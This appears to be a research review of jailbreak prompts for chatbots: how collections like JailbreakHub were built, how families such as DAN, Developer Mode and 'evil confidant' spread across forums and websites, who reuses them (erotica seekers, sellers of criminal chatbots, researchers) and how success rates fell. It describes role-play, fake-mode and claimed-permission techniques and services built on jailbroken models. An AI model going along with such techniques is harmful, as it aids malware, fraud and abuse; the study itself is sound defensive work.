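| JailbreakHub relabeled, Piet and colleagues | Prompts that work with any payload | 938 of 2,674 supposed jailbreaks |
| Sample of real chats, Piet and colleagues | Jailbreaks spotted by hand among requests that drew a toxic answer | 54 of about 19,700 requests |
| Logged conversations, Creo and colleagues | Toxic messages from the user, whatever the technique | 110,229 of 2,224,629 conversations |
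| JailbreakDB, Hong and colleagues | Jailbreaks from any source, plus plain harmful requests | 445,752 prompts |

The third and fourth rows differ by a factor of about 18 (0.3% against 5%), even though both use data from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of the gap probably comes from their different definitions. Part of it may come from the other logs that Creo and colleagues included, some of them from hacking events. Piet and colleagues also checked only requests that had drawn a toxic answer from one model, so they may have missed some jailbreaks.

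Growth is just as hard to measure, because JailbreakHub has no measure of overall chatbot use to compare its counts against. If more jailbreaks appeared in one month of 2023 than in the month before, people may have become keener on jailbreaking, or more people may have been using ChatGPT. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of a different problem, had such a measure. It counted hidden text addressed to AI systems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and divided the count by the number of new bug reports and proposed code changes. The number of findings grew 3.4 times between June and September 2026, but the rate grew only 2.2 times, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million, because GitHub itself was growing.

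The best evidence would come from searching chatbot companies' logs for near-copies of published prompts. Piet and colleagues say privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from testing on those logs. Public chat logs would be a reasonable second choice, since researchers could apply the edit-distance method to them too.

### What the collections miss

Some prompts never appear where researchers look. Shen and colleagues could find only those Discord servers that were listed in a public directory, and even on those servers some users asked others not to repost prompts, to avoid detection. More secretive groups presumably don't list themselves. Researchers who rely on tags and standard formats also miss jailbreaks that people share without a label or paste into an ordinary comment.

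Collections also miss prompts that users delete before anyone archives them. Researchers can at least estimate how many posts disappear after collection by checking the same posts again later, as *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* did in November 2026.

*Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) examined 92 repositories containing prompts of all kinds and found that eight of them held over 90% of the prompts. A researcher who samples prompts at random would mostly be studying those eight. Large collections also tend not to credit the original writers, so it's hard to tell where a prompt came from.

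Shen and colleagues used English tags and search terms, and Piet and colleagues left out jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) helps fill both gaps with the first Italian dataset of multi-message attacks labeled for jailbreak detection, collected through a red-teaming challenge. Because the participants set out to attack a model, the dataset is better evidence of what people can write than of what circulates in Italian forums.

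Both main datasets also end in December 2023. Shen and colleagues promised updates twice a year, but their published findings cover only that first year. For *PrompTrend*, a newer and much smaller collection, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) monitored Discord, Reddit, GitHub, Twitter and security forums from January to May 2025. Their software kept posts that matched a list of 127 terms and that a language model then classified as relevant. They could process 312 of the resulting 352 candidates. They then merged prompts with similar meanings, which can catch rewordings that edit distance misses, and had 198 left.

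The paper has inconsistencies. Gasmi and colleagues say elsewhere that their filters yielded 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, and they list Twitter as a main source even though none of the 198 came from it. They covered only public forums in English. The study is evidence that people were still sharing jailbreaks in 2025, but it doesn't measure whether they were sharing more or fewer than in 2023.

### The ethics of collecting and re-releasing prompts

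Shen and colleagues acknowledge that posts can contain personal information. They say they didn't try to identify anyone, reported only aggregate results, and would share an anonymized dataset. Their institutional review boards, which vet the ethics of research, didn't consider the work human-subjects research because it used public data and involved no contact with the people who wrote the posts. The researchers accept that the paper could help someone misuse a model, but think making developers aware of the problem is more important. They reported their findings to five organizations, including OpenAI and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the report.

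Piet and colleagues argue that the benefits of better defenses significantly outweigh the risks of documenting techniques that are already public. Gasmi and colleagues disguised the identities of the people who posted the prompts. They also had a policy of privately alerting developers to any prompt that scored 80 or more on their 100-point risk scale, but the highest score was 47.

The argument that the prompts are already public is reasonable for a text that thousands of people have copied, but weaker in other cases. A research dataset can keep JailbreakChat's prompts easy to find even though the site is no longer maintained. The Discord servers in JailbreakHub were only loosely public, since people needed an invite link to join. Members who asked others not to repost their prompts clearly didn't think of them as public. These members may not deserve much sympathy, but including their prompts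 in a dataset exposes the prompts to a wider audience than they had on Discord.

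## How a prompt spreads from forums to websites and repositories

Developer Mode lasted 280 days, the longest of the 11 large prompt families that Shen and colleagues described. Forty accounts shared some version of it, also the most of any family.

The Developer Mode family grew fast. Shen and colleagues found 35 Developer Mode prompts in data collected up to 7 May for the first version of their paper. Only the DAN family was larger, with 43. People kept posting new versions after that but didn't change the text much. The average length was 923 tokens in May and 934 by November. The versions became slightly less similar, with the family's closeness score falling from 0.929 to 0.878.

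Here is how it compares with some of the other large families:

| Family (Shen and colleagues' name) | First seen in 2023 | Last seen in 2023 | Days | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer Mode ("Advanced") | 8 February | 15 November | 280 | 40 |
| DAN ("Basic") | 8 January | 11 October | 276 | 39 |
| "Anarchy" | 3 April | 9 September | 159 | 22 |
| "Exception" | 16 August | 17 December | 123 | 32 |
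| "Virtualization" | 28 February | 7 May | 68 | 7 |

These dates show only when a prompt appeared in the researchers' sources, so a family of prompts may have been invented well before its earliest date, as DAN was.

### From forum to website

In 2023, jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The DAN family started on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, since someone had to notice them in a thread and upload them.

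Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord carried between 62% and 100% of the new jailbreaks each month. From September, websites carried more than 75%. Shen and colleagues think users had begun to package prompts together with chatbots and offer them on websites as a kind of service, using the forums more for promotion.

The researchers' prompts from JailbreakChat end in May and those from AIPRM end in June, so by September FlowGPT was the only website left in the data. FlowGPT was also the source of the role-play stories that Piet and colleagues excluded. The shift to websites therefore partly reflects the growth of one site with many role-play prompts, and is weaker evidence that reusable prompts like Developer Mode had moved there.

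Still, some prompt families grew large without spreading between platforms. The "Exception" prompts, which told the model that its usual ethical rules did not apply to the conversation, came from 32 accounts and appeared only on FlowGPT.

### Who does the sharing

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 (79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the sharing is by amateurs, whose prompts may not work. Commenters on these posts often discuss whether the prompts work.

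Twenty-eight accounts were much more persistent, refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days and averaging nine prompts each. These accounts, 3.5% of the total, produced about 250 prompts, more than a sixth of the collection. The busiest was a Discord account that posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

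Few accounts seem to have moved prompts from one source to another. The account totals for each source add up to 838, only 35 more than the number of distinct accounts, so nearly all accounts appear in a single source. Some people surely used different names on Reddit and Discord, but the person who moves a prompt often seems to be a stranger to the person who wrote it. If so, a writer who loses interest or has second thoughts can't do much to stop the prompt from spreading.

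It is harder to tell how the copies changed as they spread. The first version of the paper, with data from January to April 2023, reported that jailbreaks were getting shorter. The later version, with data through December, reported that they were getting longer, and that average length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text to get around new safeguards, but three peaks are weak evidence for that, especially since the overall reported trend reversed when more data was added.

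### Why some families last

Most prompt families did not spread far. Nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller families on average appeared on two sources, were posted by two accounts, and lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because some prompts work better. People pass on the ones that work and write variants, while prompts that nobody picks up soon disappear. This is plausible, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, a family of two prompts can't appear in seven places, and a family with many posts is more likely to include both an early one and a late one. Second, the obscure prompts were nearly as good. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families had an average attack success rate of 0.685, compared with 0.644 for a sample from the rest. Luck probably matters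 a lot, along with an early start and a memorable name.

Secrecy can also slow a prompt's spread. The "Anarchy" family began on Discord in April 2023 and was still only there in May. The people sharing these prompts had asked one another not to repost them, and the prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

The request may have delayed the prompts' spread by a few months, or it may have had little effect, since prompts that began on Discord generally took longer to spread. "Anarchy" reached Reddit in late August, and the last example in its family dates from 9 September, about two and a half weeks later. Exposure may have led OpenAI to block the prompts, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

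### What each kind of host adds

When someone posts a jailbreak prompt on a forum, other users try it and report back. Tags such as Reddit's "Jailbreak" label then help later visitors find it. FlowGPT also required uploaders to name the model a prompt was for, so visitors could look for prompts aimed at the chatbot they used. About 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5.

JailbreakChat ranked prompts by its users' votes. Anyone could submit a prompt, and the site published it after a brief check. *Una recopilación de jailbreaks para ChatGPT con triquiñuelas de todo tipo* (Alvy, 2023), an April 2023 post on a Spanish technology blog, described dozens of prompts that visitors could sort by age, votes or a "JB score". The site's creator, Alex Albert, also ran a newsletter about jailbreaks.

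The ranking saved newcomers from having to judge the prompts themselves. It also tended to reinforce itself, because the page listed the prompts with the most net votes first, where more people would see, try and vote for them. But users could change their votes, so a prompt that stopped working could lose its place. The top-rated prompt in Alvy's post cast ChatGPT as an evil confidant. Seven weeks later, on 9 June, the top-rated prompt was Dev Mode v2.

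Alvy also translated the evil-confidant prompt into Spanish and published it, including the slot for the reader's question. The post was a light-hearted piece about a funny website, but it gave the prompt a new audience. Comparing texts by edit distance would not identify the Spanish version as a copy.

The browser extension AIPRM adds a library of prompts to ChatGPT's own page, so users don't have to copy and paste them. It had about a million users when Shen and colleagues studied it. Only 25 of the 3,930 prompts were jailbreaks, but a user could run one as easily as any other prompt.

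GitHub users can copy a whole collection at once by "forking" its repository, which creates a complete copy under their own account. The copy stays up if the owner deletes the original. Shen and colleagues, for example, released their own dataset under a licence that lets anyone reuse and redistribute it. Ecosyste.ms' *In-The-Wild Jailbreak Prompts on LLMs*, an index entry for the repository, recorded 149 forks by the end of July 2024. Seven other repositories that consist of lists of links included it. Most of the people who forked it may well have been researchers, for whom the dataset is intended, but every fork includes all 1,405 of its jailbreaks.

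### The end of JailbreakChat

Shen and colleagues write that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues say it was maintained until 2024. Both could be right. The newest prompt that Shen and colleagues have from the site dates from May, but the site stayed online, and the Internet Archive kept saving copies until late December. If both are right, Dev Mode v2 reached the top of the site's list after people had stopped adding prompts.

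The site has since closed, but this has made little difference to the availability of its prompts, because archived copies preserve them along with their vote counts. Voting has ended, so nobody is marking down the prompts that no longer work. A person who finds the old list today can see which jailbreaks were popular in 2023, but not how well they would work against a current model.

### Why removing one copy does little

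Suppose moderators have a 90% chance of finding and deleting any given copy of a prompt, and each deletion is independent. A small family with copies from two accounts would disappear completely with probability 0.9² = 0.81. For a large family with copies from 24 accounts, the probability is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08. At least one copy would therefore survive about 92% of the time, and someone could use it to start spreading the prompt again.

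In practice the deletions wouldn't be independent, because a platform that searches for a particular text can remove every exact copy it hosts at once. But the large families were spread over about seven sources with different owners and rules, and most versions were not exact copies. None of these hosts can delete the forks, the archived pages or the text files on people's own computers.

A moderator who removes a prompt from Reddit in its first few days may well do so before anyone has uploaded it elsewhere. After a few months, removing it probably won't make the prompt unavailable, but could still keep it away from people who wouldn't go looking for it.

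A change to the model affects every copy of a prompt at once, wherever it is posted. Shen and colleagues suspect that the DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023 because OpenAI had kept patching ChatGPT against its prompts, which remained online.

### Since 2023

The figures above for time lags, contributors and lifetimes all describe 2023, and nobody has published newer ones. More recent evidence covers where people post jailbreaks, but it can't show how a prompt gets from one place to the next.

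Posts about jailbreaking have become less common on r/ChatGPT, the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a language model to label the topics of 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Jailbreaking fell from 3.8% of posts in March 2023 to 0.4%, or about one post every two days at the dataset's average of 125 posts a day.

The fall in posts about jailbreaking doesn't necessarily mean that people do it less. Dai and colleagues argue that people post about what seems new or exciting, so a topic can decline on the forum while the activity continues. They also suggest that users took some other subjects to more specialised forums, and jailbreakers have had their own since 2023. The study left out deleted and removed posts, so moderation could also explain some of the fall.

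Discord and Reddit were still the main sources in Gasmi and colleagues' 2025 collection, supplying 43% and 31%, while GitHub supplied 18% and security forums 8%. In 2023, Discord supplied about 33% of Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks, Reddit 30% and websites 36%. Gasmi and colleagues didn't monitor sites like FlowGPT, so their figures don't show whether such websites are still a source.

They also took a single snapshot, so they could not measure time lags. Their paper includes a diagram of a hypothetical jailbreak that starts in forums, moves to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and ends up on Reddit. That is close to the reverse of the usual order in 2023.

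Interest in the old collections has continued. Shen and colleagues' repository was last updated in December 2024, but its count of stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, rose from 1,686 in July 2024 to 3,718 in about June 2026. Stars measure attention, not whether anyone used the prompts or for what purpose.

The most visible change is the rise of well-known individual publishers. The most famous is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts jailbreaks for new models on X, often very soon after their release, and keeps a public collection on GitHub (though Pliny has held at least one technique back). In 2023, an unknown user's prompt needed comments and votes to reach an audience, but Pliny already has one, and many followers will assume that a new prompt works because of who posted it. A prompt used to take weeks to get from a thread to a website, but that delay could almost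 disappear when the same person announces and archives it. AI companies can follow the account too, so they may also find out sooner.

Nobody knows how much of today's copying starts with people like Pliny. Gasmi and colleagues' data can't be used to estimate it, because none of their prompts came from X, where Pliny posts.

Developer Mode prompts also remained in use after the period covered by the 2023 data. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Split Mode" Response Requests*, an undated notice from a bug-bounty programme, reports that a request to simulate "ChatGPT Developer Mode" worked on several companies' models. One of them was DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025.

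## Who reuses published prompts, and for what

When someone pastes a jailbreak into ChatGPT, usually only OpenAI has a record of it. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is one exception, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. They found that many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of text circulating online.

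### Ordinary users

Zhao and colleagues counted how often the seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared, estimating the number of users from internet addresses:

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
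| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

Three of these have names that advertise erotica, and they account for about two-thirds of the uses, so the typical person reusing a jailbreak in 2023 seems to have wanted erotica. Sexual content also made up 89% of all the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

DAN had the most users, but they used it the fewest times each. It was also the least likely of the seven to get an answer that a toxicity detector flagged, which may mean that many people tried the famous prompt and gave up on it. Developer Mode isn't on the list, even though it topped JailbreakChat's rankings in June 2023, which is another reason to be careful about estimating use from votes.

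Even if every use in the table came from a separate conversation, the seven prompts would appear in less than 1% of WildChat conversations. Piet and colleagues also found few jailbreaks there. They identified 54 by hand, only 4.5% of the 1,200 requests that had drawn a toxic answer from Mistral, an open model. They point out that a model with imperfect safety training sometimes answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, and that toxicity detectors make mistakes. The users had been writing to ChatGPT, though, so Mistral's answers don't show that ChatGPT would have answered the same requests without a jailbreak.

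WildChat's users were also unusual. They knew strangers would read their conversations, which might have deterred some people, but they had no account that could be banned. It's hard to say which of these mattered more.

Creo and colleagues looked for signs of skill instead of copying. They took about 104,000 of their 2.2 million conversations and compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses. They summarised each comparison with Cliff's delta:

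δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

Here *X* and *Y* are the scores of messages drawn at random from the two groups. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Creo and colleagues treated anything smaller than 0.15 in either direction as negligible, which covered 33 of their 36 comparisons. The largest delta was 0.20, for message length. Ignoring ties, this means messages from one group were longer in 60% of random pairings, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

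They conclude that people are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity when they write jailbreaks. But they counted any sufficiently toxic exchange as a jailbreak, and a simpler explanation is that most of these conversations contained no jailbreak technique. The average user message in WildChat was about 296 tokens long, less than a third as long as the average Developer Mode prompt. If most of the toxic conversations had begun with a pasted prompt that long, the difference in length between them and other conversations would probably have been much larger. Copied jailbreaks therefore seem to make up only a small part even of toxic use.

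The ceiling that Creo and colleagues describe applies to what ordinary people have tried so far. They warn that researchers could raise it by publishing more sophisticated attacks for laypeople to reuse.

### Services that sell jailbroken chatbots

Criminals use jailbreak prompts to build chatbots they can sell. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services offering chatbots for malware, phishing and similar work. Sellers connected a chat page to someone else's model and charged up to $199 a month for access. They either added a hidden jailbreak prompt or chose a model with no safeguards.

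Lin and colleagues list only three of the 14 services as relying on jailbreak prompts. They list five others as using uncensored models, but one of those, EscapeGPT, seems to be misclassified, because they traced it to GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak. They got the chatbot to reveal part of its hidden prompt, which told the model to be an evil confidant. A prompt on JailbreakChat gave the same instruction, and it was apparently the one that a Spanish technology blog had translated that April. EscapeGPT cost $64.98 a month, although customers could have had something very similar for free. The resemblance doesn't prove that the seller copied the prompt.

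WormGPT, the best-known of the services, took in about $28,000 in under two months, according to payments that Lin and colleagues traced to its two cryptocurrency addresses. They also paid for access but never received it, and other buyers complained of the same. The payments are good evidence that people wanted a criminal chatbot, but only weakly support the claim that WormGPT was one. The researchers had no sample to examine, so they couldn't confirm whether it used a jailbreak prompt.

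Public chatbots may have reached more people than the paid services. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe, two platforms where users can add their own instructions to a model and share the result. Of these, 174 ran on GPT-3.5. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots there. FlowGPT's counter doesn't show what people used the chatbots for, so these aren't counts of attacks. Most of the 182 jailbreak prompts in the study came from these public chatbots, and 127 were visible for anyone to copy.

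By March 2024, four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had managed to test were still running, including all three they list as relying on jailbreak prompts. Three others had stopped when OpenAI retired the older models they depended on. Nine services are too few to support much of a conclusion, but a seller whose main asset is a jailbreak prompt may depend less on any one model.

Those findings are from 2023, but sellers still present other companies' models as their own. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that the security company Cato Networks traced tools on hacking forums to commercial models from xAI and Mistral. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a service called Xanthorox, whose sellers claimed to have their own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Sellers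 may hide this because customers who knew would have less reason to pay.

Some sellers offer the jailbreak itself. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, a June 2026 report by the security company ZeroFox, describes offers of jailbreaks for recent Claude models. It also describes one forum user's claim to have got past the system prompt of Claude Fable 5 a day after Anthropic released the model to the public. ZeroFox calls these jailbreaks "alleged", which is sensible given how WormGPT's sellers treated their customers.

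### The Trim case

For a seller called Trim, a free jailbreak tutorial served as advertising. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, an account published by Cato Networks, follows Trim's posts on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to getting Claude Opus to write malware, explaining that a newcomer had to earn trust before selling anything. (Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates the post to 31 March.)

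On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans a website for weaknesses and writes a report. By Trim's account, it combined 14 conventional scanning tools with Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, a model people can run on their own servers. Trim said Claude's instructions came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, so the product may have reused someone else's text as well as Trim's own methods. The first fifty testers got free access, and Trim was looking for partners to help make money from the tool. According to Maor, Trim had bought access to Claude from a grey-market reseller for $4.

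Maor describes the tool as commercially deployed, and Mascellino writes that Trim was selling it, but the evidence consists of Trim's own posts and a reply from another forum user who vouched for the jailbreak methods. Neither Maor nor Mascellino identifies a paying customer or a victim, or reports an independent test of the tool. Trim linked to a public gallery of scans, so some version of the tool probably existed. The posts do show how quickly someone could go from publishing jailbreak methods to advertising a product said to use them.

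### Attackers who don't need a collection

Other attackers use the chatbots directly, and there is some evidence that they copy published prompts. In January 2025, Google reported a "handful" of cases in which attackers had tried publicly known jailbreaks on its Gemini models, according to the trade magazine Computer Weekly. In one case, a state-linked hacking group pasted in public prompts and added basic coding requests. Gemini wrote a short script to convert data from one format to another, then refused to write the same script in a different programming language.

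More often, attackers seem to make up a story to suit the task. Google has reported attackers posing as students and researchers. In one example from Google Threat Intelligence Group, a Chinese state-linked group told Gemini it was a security researcher. Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined logs of prompts that attackers had left behind on machines. The attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated tricks in the logs.

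That claim is also central to a fake-mode prompt, which adds the 900 tokens of persona and rules. If a sentence is often enough, professional attackers may have little use for the old collections. However, Talos could only study people careless enough to leave their logs exposed, and it gives no overall count of how often such claims failed. People also still share jailbreaks. Sophos found people on underground forums asking one another for help with them, and self-described experienced users posting examples.

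### Researchers

Researchers reuse old jailbreaks because they want fixed test items. *MasterKey* (2023) assembled 85 prompts from sources including a website and an earlier paper, and tried them on several chatbots. The prompts worked about 21% of the time on GPT-3.5 but less than 1% of the time on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. People had written most of them for ChatGPT, so a low success rate on another chatbot didn't necessarily mean it was safer in general.

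DAN is still in use as a test item. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, wanted to know whether harmless extra training weakens a model's refusals, and whether the training method makes a difference. They used six methods to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on material such as school maths problems. They then tested the results with DAN and four other published jailbreaks from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. (They credit DAN to Shen and colleagues, who collected it, and not to the student who came up with it.)

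The choice of training method made little difference to how often DAN worked on models trained with up to 50,000 tokens of maths, but the differences grew with more training. DAN worked most often on models trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, or by DPO, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It worked least often after ORPO, which combines the two approaches.

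An old prompt is a reasonable choice for this experiment. Every version started from the same model, so they all shared any training Meta had already done against DAN. If DAN works more often after the new training, that training has probably weakened the model's safeguards.

The choice of prompt can still affect the ranking. When Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the maths results over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training, ordinary fine-tuning had a jailbreak success rate of 8.5%, lower than every other method except ORPO. In the DAN results for heavily trained models alone, it looks like one of the worst methods. Both results can be right because they measure different things, but "more vulnerable to jailbreaks" is too broad a description of either.

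Researchers also reuse published attacks in larger automated tests. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) combined each of 100 harmful requests with nine published families of attack, making 900 prompts. The families included appeals to authority and assigned personas, the two closest to Developer Mode. Bin Safi sent the prompts to two open models and had eight other models grade the answers, giving each grader the same instructions and text.

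The grades varied widely between graders. One grader labeled 1.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as complying with the harmful request, while another labeled 24.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, one grader found no compliant answers among the 900 and another found 179. Some of the smaller graders labeled harmful answers as evasive, apparently because several of the attacks ask for the answer as a story or historical account, which looked like dodging the question. Two researchers using different graders could therefore run the same published prompts on the same model and report very different success rates.

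A public test loses some of its value once developers have trained against it, even with a perfect grader. Piet and colleagues say that companies add known jailbreaks to their safety training, and that this has changed which jailbreaks work. As with Dev Mode v2, a model that refuses DAN may only have learned to recognise that prompt, so a score of zero doesn't show how it would respond to the same trick in unfamiliar words.

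Old published prompts remain useful for checking that an update hasn't undone earlier protection, which is close to how Vennemeyer and colleagues use them. They are much less useful as evidence that a new model is hard to jailbreak. Testing that requires attacks the developer hasn't seen, and publishing those attacks lets developers see them, so testers then need new ones.

### Training data

Developers may also reuse jailbreak prompts by accident, as training data. The prompts have been on the public web since 2023, so developers have probably trained recent models on many copies, along with arguments, screenshots and news stories about them.

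In safety training, by contrast, a developer deliberately pairs a jailbreak with a refusal, as Lin and colleagues recommend doing with the prompts they released. On the open web, nobody has chosen what follows the prompt. It might be a forbidden answer that someone posted as proof, or a comment that the trick no longer works.

Training on these pages could therefore make a model more or less susceptible to the prompts. If it sees many examples of Developer Mode followed by an unrestricted answer, it might become more likely to continue the pattern. Pages that call the same text a jailbreak might instead help it recognise the trick, which later safety training could build on.

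Zhao and colleagues came close to testing the harmful possibility when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older open model, on raw WildChat conversations collected up to July 2023. The data would have included jailbreaks that worked, and it covered April and May, when the chatbot wrote toxic messages more often than its users did. The resulting model, WildLlama, did slightly better overall than two similar open models on MT-bench, a test of general abilities such as writing, coding and maths. But MT-bench doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the jailbreaks.

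These experiments don't test this question. A test would compare two copies of a model trained on the same data, except that one copy would get an equal amount of ordinary text in place of the jailbreak pages. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that even training on maths problems can make a model easier to jailbreak, so without the replacement text, a researcher might blame the jailbreak pages for damage that any extra training would have done.

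## How well published prompts work, then and now

The famous jailbreak prompts from old collections have mostly stopped working on the big chatbots. The same cover stories in new words work on some models but not others. Experts still find new jailbreaks, although this now takes far more effort on the best-defended models.

### What the prompts could do in 2023

To test the prompts they had collected, Shen and colleagues picked five from each of the 11 large families: the earliest, the latest, the one closest to the rest of its family, and two at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. The researchers added each question to the end of each prompt and ran every combination five times on each of six models, which produced 13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250 samples per model.

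| Model | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt | Best Developer Mode prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 | 0.884 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 | 0.864 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 | 0.897 |

The best prompt failed on GPT-3.5 only about once in 500 attempts. Each prompt was tried 1,950 times per model, so luck can't explain such a high success rate. People wrote these prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones also worked on other developers' models. Developer Mode was among the most effective prompt families, and its best prompt tied for the highest success rate on Google's PaLM 2.

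The averages are harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 already answered 41% of the list without a jailbreak. The overall average of 0.685 obscures the prompts' larger effect on the six more dangerous subjects, which GPT-3.5 nearly always refused (fraud, malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and other illegal activity). On those, the average success rate rose from 0.09 to 0.60. On the other seven, which included legal opinions and financial advice, the rate rose only from 0.69 to 0.76.

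Sometimes a jailbreak made a model answer fewer questions. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of questions about political lobbying when asked directly, but an average of 90% when a jailbreak prompt was added. In one case, it wrote campaign emails when asked directly, but declined under a jailbreak that gave it a sexual persona, because emails weren't the persona's purpose. Dolly answered almost every question without a jailbreak, so the prompts could hardly raise its answer rate.

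### How the old prompts stopped working

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. On the June 2023 version, the average success rate was 0.671, about the same as before. On the version OpenAI released on 6 November, it was 0.103. The best prompt reached 0.477, and 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) fell below 0.1.

The rate without a jailbreak hardly changed, at 0.416, so adding a famous jailbreak to a question made the November version about a quarter as likely to answer it. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came after one of the blocked prompts. As Shen and colleagues suspect, OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves, rather than making GPT-3.5 stricter about harmful questions in general.

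A safeguard like this doesn't affect ordinary users, but it blocks only the prompts it detects. Shen and colleagues found that small changes to the prompts restored much of their lost effectiveness. Prompts from smaller families, which OpenAI may have been less likely to know about, also remained slightly more effective. Their average success rate was 0.162, and three of the 129 in the sample still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

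A year later, the big chatbots had apparently become resistant to DAN but not to role play in general. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, gives results for 17 popular chatbot products as of November 2024. The testers entered the prompts and checked the answers by hand. DAN prompts succeeded 7.5% to 9.2% of the time, depending on the goal. Prompts that gave the chatbot some other character to play succeeded 48.5% to 69.9% of the time, and those that hid the request in a story did slightly better. The testers used only five prompts of each kind, so a different five might have produced quite different numbers, but the gap is too large to dismiss. DAN is itself a role-playing prompt, and it probably fails more often than the others because it is so well known.

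Developers now routinely check for old jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes testing the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. A prompt as well known as Dev Mode v2 would probably work poorly on that model. Smaller developers may be less thorough, and people can still download older models that nobody will patch.

### Answers that don't help

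Every success rate depends on a person or a program deciding which answers count as successes. A model can stop refusing and still write something useless. Souly and colleagues called these cases "empty jailbreaks" in 2024 and built the StrongREJECT benchmark to address them. Its grader checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort failed jailbreaks into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers and incorrect answers. Suppose a model had learned to refuse questions about baking bread. After a jailbreak, it might give an irrelevant answer about how to open a sandwich shop, an unhelpful one that says only to mix the ingredients and put them in the oven, or an incorrect one with a detailed recipe that uses plaster instead of flour. A grader that only checks for an apology would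 count all three as successes.

To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues ran five methods of attack on four models, using 200 harmful requests. Five graduate students judged the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. The researchers then compared these verdicts with those of automated graders. Averaging their results over the 20 combinations of attack and model gives the following:

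| Grader | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Human graders | 11% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 39% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues' own grader | 10% |

GPT-4, a common choice of grader, overestimated the success rate by about 27 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' own grader came closest to the human verdicts because it compares each answer with a list of what a complete one would cover. Without the list, its estimates rose too. The most common failure was an unhelpful answer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attacks themselves, because they surround the request with so much distracting material that the model says little about it.

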